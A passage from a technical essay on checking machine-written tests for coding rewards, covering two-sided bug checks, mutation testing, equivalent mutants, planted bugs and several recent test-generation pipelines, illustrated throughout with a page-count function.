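An import error can come from the environment or from the test. If B imports `page_count` and passes in the same copy of the repository, the environment works and D's import line caused the error.

*Arctic-SWE* automates part of this. It records the result of every assertion in the official tests on both versions and looks for "binding" assertions, which fail on the buggy code and pass on the gold code. This method would find one binding assertion in A and none in D, which never reaches its assertion. It might also find none in a valid test for a crash if the crash happens before the first assertion, so a test without a binding assertion needs review before anyone deletes it.

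Another warning sign is that every program fails in the same way. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) examined eight coding agents on SWE-bench and found three tasks where all eight failed for the same reason. In one task the tests could not be set up, and in another the runner could not collect them. In the third, every agent passed all the tests, but the benchmark still recorded a failure. The maintainers confirmed all three faults. Training on those tasks would have given every correct program a reward of zero.

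### Deciding about each test or the whole suite

SWT-Bench states its condition for a successful suite formally. Let R be the buggy repository, X the gold patch, and R∘X the repository after the patch. T is the generated suite, and exec(s, R) is the outcome of test s on R, either P for pass or F for fail. The suite reproduces the bug if

$$\exists\, s\in T:\ \mathrm{exec}(s,R)=F \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall\, s\in T:\ \mathrm{exec}(s,R\circ X)=P$$

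At least one test in the suite must fail before the patch, and all must pass after it. A and B together meet this condition. B alone does not, because it passes before the patch, and a suite that includes C or D does not, because both fail after it. Lu and colleagues impose the same two requirements, but an unresolved run satisfies neither.

The condition applies only to the generated tests. A project's existing tests would often violate it. Mündler and colleagues found that an average of 5.0 existing tests per task fail both before and after the gold patch, and 1.5 pass before it but fail after it. A few tasks with hundreds of such tests raise these averages.

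SWT-Bench grades the test writer, so it makes sense to reject a whole suite for one bad test. A developer who needs tests for a reward can instead delete C and D and keep A and B. The developer should delete the invalid tests before applying the bug check to the rest. Suppose the model had written only B and D, and the bug check ran first. If any error counts as a failure, D would make the suite fail on the buggy version, so the suite would meet the bug check. The reference check would then delete D, leaving only B, which passes on both versions and can't detect the bug.

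Applying the bug check to each test as well, and deleting every test that doesn't fail on the buggy version, would remove B, which can catch other mistakes. Suppose the policy writes `n // k + 1`, a natural mistake when trying to round up. For 10 items it returns 4, which is correct, so it passes A. For 9 items it also returns 4, which is wrong. Only B catches this error, so without B the wrong program gets the full reward.

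More tests like A would not help. The original bug gives a wrong answer exactly when n is not a multiple of k, and `n // k + 1` gives a wrong answer exactly when n is a multiple of k. So `n // k + 1` passes every test that checks one correct page count and fails on the buggy version. A per-test bug check would therefore delete every single-value test that could catch the new mistake, however many the model wrote.

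The result would also depend on how the model arranged its code. If it had put the assertions of A and B into one test function, that function would fail on the buggy version and pass on the reference, so the per-test check would keep both assertions. If they were in separate functions, the check would discard one. There is no obvious reason why layout should decide which programs earn a reward.

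Each test should have to pass on the fixed version, but the tests that do should be checked against the buggy version together, as a suite. SWE-bench similarly keeps pass-to-pass tests, which pass on both versions, alongside its fail-to-pass tests.

This choice can let through overspecified and trivial tests. The buggy version and the reference share most of their code, so a test that passes on both may be overspecified. For example, it might require `page_count(10, 0)` to raise Python's `ZeroDivisionError`, as both versions do, although the task doesn't mention k = 0. A suite with one strong test can also pass a suite-level check with any number of trivial ones, each of which takes time to run. A per-test requirement becomes more reasonable when the check includes several different wrong programs, because B would meet it if `n // k + 1` were one of them.

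## What the check borrows from mutation testing

Mutation testing judges tests by whether they catch wrong programs. Richard Lipton proposed the idea in a student paper in 1971, and *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) presented it to working programmers. The bug check is the smallest possible case of mutation testing, with only one buggy program, so research on mutation testing gives some idea of what the check will miss.

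### Planting small bugs

Mutation testing starts with a program and a test suite that the program passes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every mutant. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and a mutant that passes the whole suite "survives".

The tool changes the program by fixed rules called mutation operators. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses six kinds for Python programs. Four of them swap one Python operator for another, for example `+` for `-`, `<` for `<=`, `and` for `or`, or `+=` for `-=`. The fifth changes constants, and the sixth inserts signs such as a minus. Some tools also delete whole statements. These rules don't depend on what the program is for, so a tool can produce thousands of mutants quickly, although running the test suite on all of them takes time.

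Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. These are equivalent mutants, and the mutation score leaves them out:

$$MS(T)=\frac{K}{M-E}$$

K is the number of mutants that suite T kills, M is the total number of mutants, and E is the number of equivalent ones.

In the `page_count` example, the reference solution is `-(-n // k)`, and the two tests worth keeping were A, which expects 4 pages for 10 items at 3 per page, and B, which expects 3 pages for 9 items. The table shows five other versions of the function. Some contain larger edits than a mutation tool would make, because all five are meant to resemble mistakes a programmer might make.

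| Version | Result for A (should be 4) | Result for B (should be 3) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n // k` | 3 | 3 | A kills it |
| `n // k + 1` | 4 | 4 | B kills it |
| `(n + k - 2) // k` | 3 | 3 | A kills it |
| `-(-n // 3)` | 4 | 3 | Survives |
| `(n + k - 1) // k` | 4 | 3 | Equivalent for positive whole numbers |

The suite kills three of the four versions that it could kill, so its score is 75%. The surviving version always uses a page size of 3, and it passes because both tests use that size too. Adding the test `page_count(10, 5) == 2` kills this version and raises the score to 100%.

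Developers can use survivors this way, as hints about missing tests. *Long Term Effects of Mutation Testing* (Fraser, Ivanković and Just, 2021), a paper from Google, recommends mutants for this purpose because a planted bug that no test catches suggests a specific test to add. It also acknowledges that mutation testing was not yet well established in industry, partly because the tools had only recently begun to scale. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier work that includes a safety-critical industrial system of about 60,000 lines, whose tests improved with the help of mutants.

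### A mutation score with one mutant

The two-sided check is mutation testing with a single mutant, the buggy version. Since there is only one mutant and it is not equivalent to the correct program, the mutation score can only be 0 or 1, and the pipeline keeps the suites that score 1. Running the suite on the known-correct fix corresponds to mutation testing's starting condition that the original program passes the suite.

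The two-sided check gives only a score of 0 or 1, so it can't distinguish test A alone from A and B together. Both pass because A rejects the original bug, `n // k`. Measured against the four non-equivalent versions in the table, A alone scores 50% and the pair scores 75%. However, the single wrong version in a repository task is a bug that somebody really made, which can't be said of most mutants.

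Both methods also treat the original program as correct. If the reference for `page_count` were mistakenly `n // k` and one of the mutants used the correct formula, test C, which wrongly expects 3 pages for 10 items, would kill that mutant and raise the mutation score.

In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) set two separate conditions. The program must give the intended output on every test input, and every similar program that isn't equivalent to it must give a different output on at least one input. Only the second condition involves mutants, and checking the first requires someone who knows the intended outputs. In a pipeline that computes expected outputs by running the reference, the reference always passes its own tests, so nobody has checked the first condition.

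### Why small changes might be enough

A program can be wrong in endless ways, and mutation testing tries only a few of them. Two assumptions justify this.

Under the competent programmer hypothesis, Budd and colleagues assume that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is correct or close to correct. Testers then only have to rule out the incorrect programs that are close to a correct one. If a program passes a test that does this, Budd and colleagues conclude that it is either correct or "pathological", meaning that no competent programmer would have written it.

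There are still far too many programs close to the correct one to test against them all, so mutation testing relies on a second assumption, the coupling effect. DeMillo and colleagues wrote that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. A suite that kills all the one-change mutants should therefore catch most bugs involving several changes.

A test that kills simple mutants can still miss a bug that combines them, as the original bug in `page_count` shows. Changing `-(-n // k)` to `n // k` means deleting two minus signs, but a mutation tool deletes one at a time. With only one sign missing, the function never returns a positive number, so test B kills both mutants. But B passes on the real bug, where both signs are missing.

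A tool might also replace `//` with `/`, which divides without rounding. For 9 items this mutant returns 3.0, which Python treats as equal to 3, so B doesn't kill it. For 10 items it returns 3.33, so A kills it. For numbers of ordinary size, this mutant and the original bug both give wrong results whenever n is not a multiple of k, so any test that kills the mutant also catches the bug. The coupling effect holds here only because of this mutant.

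Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for some very restricted kinds of program. One is the decision table, a list of yes/no conditions with a set of rules. Each rule gives the required answer to every condition ("yes", "no" or "don't care") and the actions to take. A mutant changes one "don't care" to "yes" or "no". A table with n conditions and m rules has at most 2nm mutants, and killing each one takes at most one test input, although there are $2^n$ possible inputs. They showed that inputs which exercise every rule and kill every non-equivalent mutant also distinguish the table from every non-equivalent table with the same conditions and actions.

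The proof requires every rule to have a different set of actions. Without that requirement the result is false, as Budd and colleagues show with a counterexample that has four conditions. Two tables agree on eight inputs that kill every mutant of one of them, but they differ on the input "no, no, yes, no". If the coupling effect can fail for a table with four conditions, it can certainly fail for a web framework. Experiments are needed to measure how often it fails in ordinary software.

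### Equivalent mutants and thresholds

It is easy to prove that `(n + k - 1) // k` and `-(-n // k)` are equal for positive whole numbers, but no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

Budd and colleagues concluded from this that no automatic method can always produce a set of inputs that kills every non-equivalent program in a neighbourhood of the original, if that neighbourhood is broad enough to make equivalence undecidable. Such a method would let anyone decide whether a program in the neighbourhood is equivalent by running it and the original on those inputs and comparing the outputs. For the same reason, no tool can always find E in the formula for the mutation score.

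Researchers approximate equivalence in different ways. Papadakis and colleagues used a large pool of tests to decide which mutants to treat as equivalent. This can inflate a suite's score, because some mutants that survive the pool are not equivalent, just hard to kill. If the pool contained only A and B, `-(-n // 3)` would count as equivalent and the suite would get a perfect score. Zhu and colleagues apply simple rules when they create mutants, such as checking that a changed constant differs from the old one, but a rule like that can't tell whether a rewritten formula is equivalent. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asks three language models whether each mutant is equivalent to the gold patch and takes the majority verdict, which may be wrong in either direction.

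Mistakes about equivalence matter most when a pipeline keeps only suites above a fixed score. Suppose it requires 90% and leaves equivalent mutants in the total. Even after the extra test for a page size of 5, the `page_count` suite kills four versions out of five and scores 80%. No valid test can raise that score, so the pipeline would discard every possible suite for this problem. If a share e of the mutants is equivalent, the highest possible score is 1 − e. This share varies by program, so a fixed threshold removes some problems because of how their reference solutions are written, however good the tests are. Lowering the threshold to 60% would keep `page_count`, but it would also accept A and B without the extra test.

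A pipeline might instead ask a model for more tests until the mutation score is high enough. The model could then write `page_count(10, -3) == -3`. The reference solution returns −3 for this input, while `(n + k - 1) // k` returns −2, so the test passes the reference check and kills the "equivalent" mutant. But the test is overspecified, because a page can't hold −3 items. It would deny the reward to a policy that wrote the mutant's formula, which is correct for valid page sizes.

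A developer who reads through surviving mutants by hand can dismiss the equivalent ones, losing only some time, but an automatic filter has nobody to do this. It is safer to use the mutation score to compare suites for the same problem, since the equivalent mutants are the same for every suite and don't change the ranking. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) left equivalent mutants in their data for *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* because they only compared suites and never interpreted the absolute scores.

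### Do mutants predict real bugs?

An early study, Andrews (2005), concluded that mutants are similar to real faults, and that faults planted by hand seem to be harder to detect than real ones. But its real faults all came from one C program of about 6,000 lines, which had 38 of them. Other researchers later repeated the experiment on the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation.

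Just and colleagues collected 357 real bugs from five Java programs with 321,000 lines in total. They selected the bugs with essentially the two-sided check, and also inspected the tests by hand to confirm that the bug caused the failure. For each bug, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that revealed the bug. If mutants resemble real bugs, the suite with the extra test should also kill more mutants.

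Adding the extra test increased the number of killed mutants in 362 of 480 comparisons. Part of this effect came from running more of the code. The number rose in 94% of cases when the extra test reached new statements, but in only 59% when it reached none, and the average gain in those cases was only two mutants.

Seventy-three percent of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant. For the remaining 95, the tests that revealed them killed no additional mutants. Better mutation operators could have imitated 32 of these bugs. For example, one programmer had used `indexOf`, which finds the first dot in a name, where `lastIndexOf` was needed. Just and colleagues couldn't think of a suitable operator for the other 63 bugs, 17% of the total. In 37 of them, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. Seven came from code that shouldn't have been there, which is hard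 to imitate by mutating a correct program that doesn't contain it.

Those comparisons show that suites which catch a real bug tend to kill more mutants. Filtering suites by mutation score relies on the reverse, that suites which kill more mutants tend to catch more real bugs. Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found a positive correlation, usually moderate or strong, between mutation score and bug detection. But they didn't control for the number of tests in a suite. A longer suite usually kills more mutants and catches more bugs, so suite length alone could produce the correlation.

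Papadakis and colleagues controlled for suite size. They used 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs from C programs, and for each bug drew thousands of random suites from a large pool of tests. When the suites varied in size, the correlation between mutation score and detecting the bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, it fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

The test suites with the highest mutation scores still did better at catching bugs. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. The top suites were significantly more likely to catch the bug for 138 of the 231 Java bugs and 59 of the 68 C bugs. For those bugs, the chance of detection was higher by an average of about 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C.

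The two results are compatible because most mutants are unrelated to any given bug. For about half the bugs, at least one mutant failed almost the same tests as the bug, but only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like the bug. A difference between scores of 60% and 65% therefore probably comes from irrelevant mutants. A suite that scores near the top of the range has killed nearly all the mutants, including the few that resemble the bug.

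If suites differ in length, a moderate threshold would mostly favour the long ones. This is only partly desirable in a reward, because each extra test might be overspecified and may add little. In a pilot experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a model write 20 tests for each problem and found that the best quarter, typically the first five, accounted for over 85% of the mutation score.

### Evidence from code that models wrote

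All of those bugs came from human programmers. Yu and colleagues provide some evidence about bugs written by language models, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repository tasks that people have checked. They first added tests for relevant lines of code that the old tests didn't run. Then a language model wrote mutants of the gold patch, each of which had to pass the existing tests but contain a subtle mistake, and they added tests to reject those mutants. Thirty leading coding agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%.

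That is encouraging, since the agents wrote their patches independently of the mutants. But the total includes rejections by both kinds of added tests, and a rejection shows that a patch is wrong only if the test is correct.

In one example, a Django task involved passing a database password to another program that accepts only text, so the gold patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`. Twenty-five patches left out this call and still passed, because the original test used a password that was already text. Just and colleagues had earlier found four real bugs with very similar omissions that the usual mutation operators missed, and proposed a new operator for them that replaces a call with its own argument.

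Zhu and colleagues offer a less direct comparison. They rewarded a small model for writing tests that killed new mutants, then compared it with CodeRM-8B, an earlier test-writing model. On an extended version of HumanEval, the small model's tests killed 74% of the mutants, compared with 46% for CodeRM-8B. When the tests were used to choose the best of ten candidate programs for each problem, accuracy was 3.05% higher than with the previous state of the art, a fairly small gain next to the increase in killed mutants. But the ten candidates limit how much any tests can help, so the comparison probably understates the value of the better tests.

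### Where the comparison breaks down

A mutation score does not measure false rejects. Every mutant it counts is a wrong program, so rejecting more programs can only raise the score. For example, a test could open the source file and check for the exact text `-(-n // k)`. It would pass on the reference solution and kill every mutant, but it would also reject any correct program the policy writes without that text.

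Real tests show a milder version of this. On MBPP+, the tests from Zhu and colleagues' model killed more mutants than those from Qwen3-14B, a larger general-purpose model (70% against 67%), but passed on the correct program less often (78% against 80%). A pipeline that ranked the two sets only by mutants killed would pick the tests from Zhu and colleagues' model, and would need the reference check to remove the extra tests that fail on the correct program.

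Equivalent mutants are more useful here than the mutants that count towards the mutation score. A correct suite should accept an equivalent mutant such as `(n + k - 1) // k`, so a test that rejects it is probably at fault. Yu and colleagues use equivalent mutants to find such tests and have a model loosen them. The method depends on recognising equivalent mutants, and a few rewrites of the gold patch won't include every correct approach.

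The other difficulty is that mutation testing was designed for a different situation. Budd and colleagues make small changes to the program whose correctness is in doubt. A reward pipeline makes small changes to the reference solution, but the programs in doubt are the policy's, which are written without access to the reference. The policy may use a different correct method and make a small mistake in it. For example, if the reference is `-(-n // k)`, the policy may write `(n + k - 2) // k`, which is one digit away from the correct `(n + k - 1) // k`. A tool that makes single changes to the reference would never produce that program.

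A mistake may also come from the choice of method. Many Python programmers would write `page_count` as `math.ceil(n / k)`, which divides and then rounds up. This version passes A, B and the test for a page size of 5, which together have a mutation score of 100% on the versions in the table. But `/` produces a floating-point number, which has only about 16 significant digits. For $10^{17}+1$ items at one per page, the function returns $10^{17}$, one page too few. Websites don't have that many items, but contest problems often use very large numbers, so the error could produce a wrong answer there. Four of the 63 bugs for which Just and colleagues found no suitable mutation operator were also numerical errors.

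Training also has no equivalent of the competent programmer that mutation testing assumes. Budd and colleagues could set pathological programs aside because a sensible person wouldn't write them, but a policy gets the same reward for a pathological program as for a sensible one if both pass the tests.

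## Choosing the wrong programs that tests must reject

The bug check is only as demanding as the wrong program it uses. Test A, `page_count(10, 3) == 4`, rejects the original bug `n // k` but accepts `n // k + 1`, a weakness that checking against only the original bug would not reveal. Ideally, a wrong program is subtle enough to pass weak tests and resembles the mistakes the policy will make during training.

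### Four sources of wrong programs

In repository work, the original buggy code is already available as a wrong program. Tests can usually reject it easily, since the issue describes the failure and a test only has to reproduce it. A patch that changes nothing leaves exactly this code in place. Such patches used to be common. In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) gave bugs from SWE-bench Lite to a Qwen 2.5 coding model with 14 billion parameters, and it submitted an empty patch for a third of them. But a policy that does attempt a repair will produce other wrong programs, such as a fix that covers only the example in the issue.

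The other sources require somebody to make wrong programs. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of planting bugs in 128 working Python repositories. For each method, the table shows how many candidate bugs made at least one existing test fail, and how many tests the typical successful bug broke. The last column shows how many SWE-bench Verified tasks a small model could solve after being trained on successful repairs of that kind of bug.

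| How the bug was made | Candidates that broke a test | Median tests broken | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made edit, such as removing a loop | 40.2% | 7 | 8.6% |
| Model asked to insert a bug | 56.0% | 4 | 5.7% |
| Model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4 | 8.8% |
| Model undoes an earlier pull request | 33.8% | 3 | 9.2% |
| Several planted bugs combined | 96.9% | 15 | Not compared |

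Combined bugs are the easiest to reject, because a test only has to detect one of them. Rule-made edits cost nothing to generate, but the rules ignore the program's purpose, and a typical edit broke more tests than a single model-written bug. The training results have margins of error of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the only clear difference is that bugs inserted on request were less useful. These results measure how well the bugs work as repair exercises, which is only indirect evidence of their value for checking tests.

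A function that a model rewrites probably resembles the policy's code more closely than one with a bug inserted on request. The model is given the description and the surrounding code but not the original body, and it tries to write a correct function, so any bugs are unintentional. Pham and colleagues also used this method. When their model rewrote a class that encodes and decodes data, one version left out the error handling and another called a similar library function with slightly different output. Eleven people with Python experience tried to tell such bugs from real ones and were right only 55% of the time.

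*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write bugs. Given the fixed file from each of 13,407 real fixes, the model learned to produce the edit that brings the bug back. In a second version, the model describes the bug in words and another model makes the edit without being told that it is a bug. Three engineers compared these bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified, and judged the generated bug more likely to occur in practice in 55.9% of pairs for the first version and 61.2% for the second. Four coding models fixed 17% to 37% of the second version's bugs, compared with 70% to 97% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

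But a bug that is hard to repair may still be easy for a test to catch. A crash with an obscure cause can take days to fix, even though any test that triggers it will fail. So neither the engineers' preferences nor the repair rates show how good a test has to be to catch these bugs.

Failed attempts at the same task, especially the policy's own, are the closest match to what training will produce. They range from programs that crash immediately, which any test rejects, to programs that get one boundary case wrong. But it is hard to tell which attempts are wrong beyond those the existing tests already catch. An attempt that passes every trusted test may be correct, or it may have a bug those tests miss, which would make it the kind of wrong program a developer needs.

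### When the tests are checking the bug

Pipelines that plant bugs usually run the existing tests on each bug before using it. SWE-smith keeps a bug only if it makes at least one previously passing test fail, and discards bugs that make the test run take more than two minutes. SWE-Synth and SWE-at-Scale also require a test failure.

These pipelines use tests that are assumed to be good to check whether an edit is really a bug. The bug check looks the same but does the reverse, using a program assumed to be wrong to check whether the tests are good enough to detect the error. In these pipelines, a failing test confirms that the edit broke something, but it is no evidence that the tests would catch any other mistake.

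Suppose the repository for `page_count` has only test A. A pipeline plants the bug `n // k`, A fails, and the pipeline keeps the bug. It then plants `n // k + 1`, A passes, and the pipeline discards this bug as harmless. The finished dataset has one task, and its tests reject every bug in it. But when the policy tries to repair `n // k`, it may write `n // k + 1` and get the full reward, even though the discarded bug had already shown that A misses this error.

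About half of all candidates fail this requirement. SWE-smith kept 50.1%, or 50,137 tasks. Pham and colleagues generated 21,804 altered programs and kept 9,459, or 43%, after removing those that passed every test or didn't compile. SWE-at-Scale reports higher yields, 72.6% for the first version and 94.0% for the second, but it counts a target file as a success if at least one of up to five attempts worked. Its rule also requires a person to judge that the change is not trivial, such as replacing the code with `pass`. When Chen and colleagues used the first version to generate 200 candidates for each of 50 files, about 47% of the candidates were usable.

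A discarded candidate may be harmless, or it may be a bug that the tests missed. Yang and colleagues give both explanations for their yields, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove realistic bugs where test coverage is poor. The yield alone can't show how many discarded candidates were real bugs. A mutation score computed on the remaining bugs would be 100% however weak the tests were, because the pipeline removed every bug the tests missed.

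Pham and colleagues also chose some of the code to rewrite according to how well the tests covered it. If deg(c) is the number of tests that run component c, the probability of choosing it was

$$P(c)=\frac{\deg(c)}{\sum_i \deg(c_i)}$$

A function that 30 tests run is therefore ten times as likely to be chosen as one that three tests run. This method makes sense for producing bugs that tests can confirm, and it accounts for 41% of the dataset. But it puts the bugs where the tests are strongest, so they are even less informative about the rest of the suite.

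A developer can find weak tests by looking at the discarded candidates, removing the harmless ones and writing tests that reject the others. Yu and colleagues did something similar in SWE-ABS by requiring their mutants to pass the existing tests.

### Tests that break nearly correct programs

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, from August 2026, describes RobustTests, a method that uses wrong programs to write and select tests for contest problems. A language model first writes many faulty programs for each problem. RobustTests keeps those that pass at least one of the problem's original tests and fail at least one, on the reasoning that these are close to correct. If several programs pass and fail the same tests, it keeps only one.

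A test-writing model then receives a batch of these programs and writes inputs intended to make them fail. A separate program removes illegal inputs, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. Only tests that at least one faulty program fails remain.

In its last step, RobustTests chooses a small, varied set of tests. It records which wrong programs each test rejects, groups tests with similar records, and takes representatives from each group. The table shows four possible tests for `page_count` and three wrong versions of the function.

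| Test | `n // k` | `n // k + 1` | `-(-n // 3)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3) gives 4 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| (11, 3) gives 4 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| (9, 3) gives 3 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| (10, 5) gives 2 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The first two tests have identical records, so if there is room for only three tests, RobustTests would drop one of those two and keep the others.

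The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems of moderate difficulty, with about 40 tests for each, and measured its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The model scored 65.41 with the original tests. Adding the newly written tests without the selection step raised the score to 66.82, selecting varied tests without writing new ones raised it to 66.91, and doing both raised it to 67.84. Choosing better among the existing tests helped about as much as writing new ones and takes far fewer resources.

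All those runs used the standard reward of one or zero. The full method also gives partial credit: a program that passes every test gets 1.1, one that passes none gets −0.1, and any other gets a tenth of the share of tests it passes. This raised the score to 68.39. The paper reports an advantage of about three points over other ways of generating tests, but the strongest competitor scored 66.21 with the standard reward, so the gain from better tests alone is about 1.6 points, which is still worthwhile.

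The faulty programs have a limitation similar to that of planted bugs. Each one fails at least one original test, so the pool can't include wrong programs that pass the whole original suite. New tests may still catch such programs by accident, and the training results suggest that some do.

A test can also break a faulty program and still be invalid. About 30% of the raw tests had illegal inputs that the separate program caught, and the researchers found by hand that about 10% of the accepted tests were still invalid. The reference ran without trouble on all of them. Illegal inputs may even be effective at breaking faulty programs, since the reference and a nearly correct program can easily handle them differently.

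### Mutants that the test writer never sees

If a test writer can see the wrong programs, it may write tests that fit them too closely. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SessionFarmer, a pipeline designed to prevent this. It turns records of developers working with coding agents into benchmark tasks. Its tests evaluate models rather than train them, but the same check could be used for a reward.

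One model, the task author, writes the task description as a list of separate requirements, along with mutants of the gold patch that each break exactly one requirement. A second model then writes the test suite, which must pass on the gold patch in three fresh runs and fail on the unmodified repository. The suite must also reject each mutant with a test linked to the requirement it breaks, so that an unrelated failure doesn't count as catching the mutant.

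The test writer never sees the mutants' code. If a mutant passes the suite, the test writer learns only which requirement the mutant breaks, what kind of input triggers the problem, and what goes wrong. The test writer can submit up to three versions of the suite.

Suppose one mutant of `page_count` is `-(-n // 3)`, which ignores the requested page size. A test writer shown this code might write a test that searches the source file for the number 3. That test would reject the mutant, but it would also accept `-(-n // 4)`, which has the same fault, and might reject correct code with a 3 somewhere else. If the test writer is told only that the function ignores the page size, it has to write a test that calls the function with different page sizes and checks the results, which catches both faulty versions.

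Even when the code is hidden, the test writer still learns which inputs trigger the mistake. The suite could therefore be better at catching mistakes that the task author thought of than other mistakes. To address this, SessionFarmer adds a second stage, in which another model attempts the task without seeing the tests. The test writer reads the attempt and compares its own judgement of it with the test results. If they disagree, the test writer revises the tests, which must then pass all the earlier checks again.

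Lu and colleagues examined 30 tasks where this process had changed the tests, using GPT-6 Astra to judge whether patches from GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5 were correct. The first drafts of the tests rejected 68% of Terra's correct patches and 81% of GPT-5.5's, while the final suites rejected 34% and 49%. But the share of incorrect patches that passed rose from 8% to 24% for Terra and from 13% to 30% for GPT-5.5, as the revisions loosened tests that had been too strict. These tasks are probably worse than average because they needed revision. But the final suites rejected every mutant and still accepted about a quarter of the incorrect patches, which suggests that the mutants were a poor sample of the agents' mistakes.

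### Adding a wrong repair

Many wrong repairs can lie between the original bug and the gold patch. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 303 tasks from 75 Python repositories. Each task includes one of these wrong repairs and two sets of tests. Functional tests check whether the patch fixes the reported problem. Constraint tests check a further requirement, adapted from a human reviewer's comment on a real pull request.

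In one task, the data-analysis library pandas should raise an error when a user tries to save an unsupported type of data, and the functional test checks that it does. A further requirement is that the error message name the type, for example "complex128". A repair that raises an error without naming the type fixes the reported problem but violates this requirement.

Every task has four versions of the program, and the tests must give the results in the table. The rules don't specify what the constraint tests should do on the first two versions.

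| Version | Functional tests | Constraint tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original repository | Pass | Not specified |
| Repository with a planted bug | Fail | Not specified |
| Repair that ignores the requirement | Pass | Fail |
| Gold repair | Pass | Pass |

The functional tests alone would pass the two-sided check, because it uses only the planted bug and the gold repair. The third version shows that the functional tests can't detect a breach of the extra requirement. The gold repair shows that one program can satisfy both sets of tests.

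Four language models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of them (34%) failed the constraint tests. Training with the functional tests alone would have rewarded all 644. Testing for the extra requirement was fair because the models had been told about it. When the instructions omitted the requirement, the share of GPT-5.5's functional repairs that met it fell from 70.5% to 54.6%. If the instructions omit the requirement, a constraint test is overspecified as a reward unless the policy could reasonably infer the requirement from the repository.

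### Keeping tests that divide the candidates

*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) decides which tests to keep without using a reference solution. It started from public contest problems and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each one as a harder problem with about 20 tests. Because the old reference program may not solve the new problem, *EvolveCoder* had eight language models write eight solutions each, and judged every test by which of these 64 candidates passed it.

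The candidates also guide the writing of new tests. In one method, the test writer gets two of the most successful candidates and three that behave very differently from one another, and tries to find cases that the current tests miss. In the other, it gets five candidates that pass and fail nearly the same tests, and must write a test that only some of them pass. The second method produced fewer redundant tests. The candidates are a good source of realistic mistakes because they are genuine attempts, and one of the eight models that wrote them was Qwen3-4B, which the researchers later trained.

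After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem rose from 10.76 to 35.04. The candidates' pass@1, the chance that a single solution passes every test, fell from 43.80% to 31.22%. Some of that fall must come from detecting more wrong programs, but wrong tests would also lower pass@1 by rejecting correct programs. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower pass rate doesn't by itself prove the tests are better, and that they can't guarantee the tests are correct.

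The training results are more encouraging. Training on the initial tests raised Qwen3-4B's average benchmark score from 44.8 to 46.6, and the three extra rounds raised it to 49.0. The score rose after each round, which would be surprising if most of the new tests were wrong.

EvolveCoder tries to remove wrong tests by dropping any test that fewer than 10% of the candidate programs pass. A very low pass rate is a reasonable warning sign, because most programs should fail a test that expects an incorrect answer. But a correct test of a hard case can have the same pass rate. With 64 candidates, at least seven must pass a test for EvolveCoder to keep it. Suppose that only five candidates solve a hard problem correctly, and that one test catches the mistakes in all the others. EvolveCoder drops that test because only five candidates pass it, even though it is the best test in the suite.

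Each surviving test on this problem accepts at least two wrong candidates. Together these tests might still reject all the wrong programs, but each is weaker than the one that was lost. The damage is greatest on hard problems, where the policy rarely writes a correct program, so even a small rate of false accepts can make most of the rewarded programs wrong. The rule can also keep a wrong test if seven candidates share its mistake, which is quite possible when five of the eight models belong to the same Qwen3 family.

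A trusted reference solution would settle many of these cases. If the reference passes a test that nearly every candidate fails, the test is probably hard rather than wrong. Without a reference, it would be safer to set such tests aside for review than to delete them automatically.

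## How many tests the check discards

The discard rates in the table below run from about 1% to 62%. Much of that range arises because some researchers measured the share of tests that failed, while others measured the share of problems left without a usable suite. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the source of some of the rates. It trained a small model to write tests and compared it with six other models by running every model's tests on reference solutions.

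| Source | Unit | Test writer | Kind of code | Side of the check | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan | 105 tests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Repository bugs | Reference | 61.9% |
| Rajan | 324 wrong patches that needed a test | Not named | Planted repository bugs | Both | 10.5% left without a valid test |
| Filippelli and colleagues | 994 tests | Two tools using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini | Repository bugs | Both | 43.8% |
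| Zeng and colleagues | About 2.26 million tests | GPT-4o-mini | Short Python problems | Reference, written by a model | 39% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 124,006 problems | GPT-4o-mini | Short Python problems | Reference, with at least five tests left | 30% |
| Shi and colleagues | Tests, each with several assertions | GPT-4o | Short Python functions | Reference | 19% to 34% |
| He and colleagues | 32,500 problems | GPT-4o | Contest problems | Reference, by agreement | 18.1% |
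| Fu and colleagues | 100 candidate inputs per problem | Not named | Contest problems | Reference, by agreement | 14% |
| Fu and colleagues | 28,315 problems | Not named | Contest problems | Reference, by agreement | 1.2% |

Only two rows include the bug check, so most of these rates measure wrong tests and leave out weak ones.
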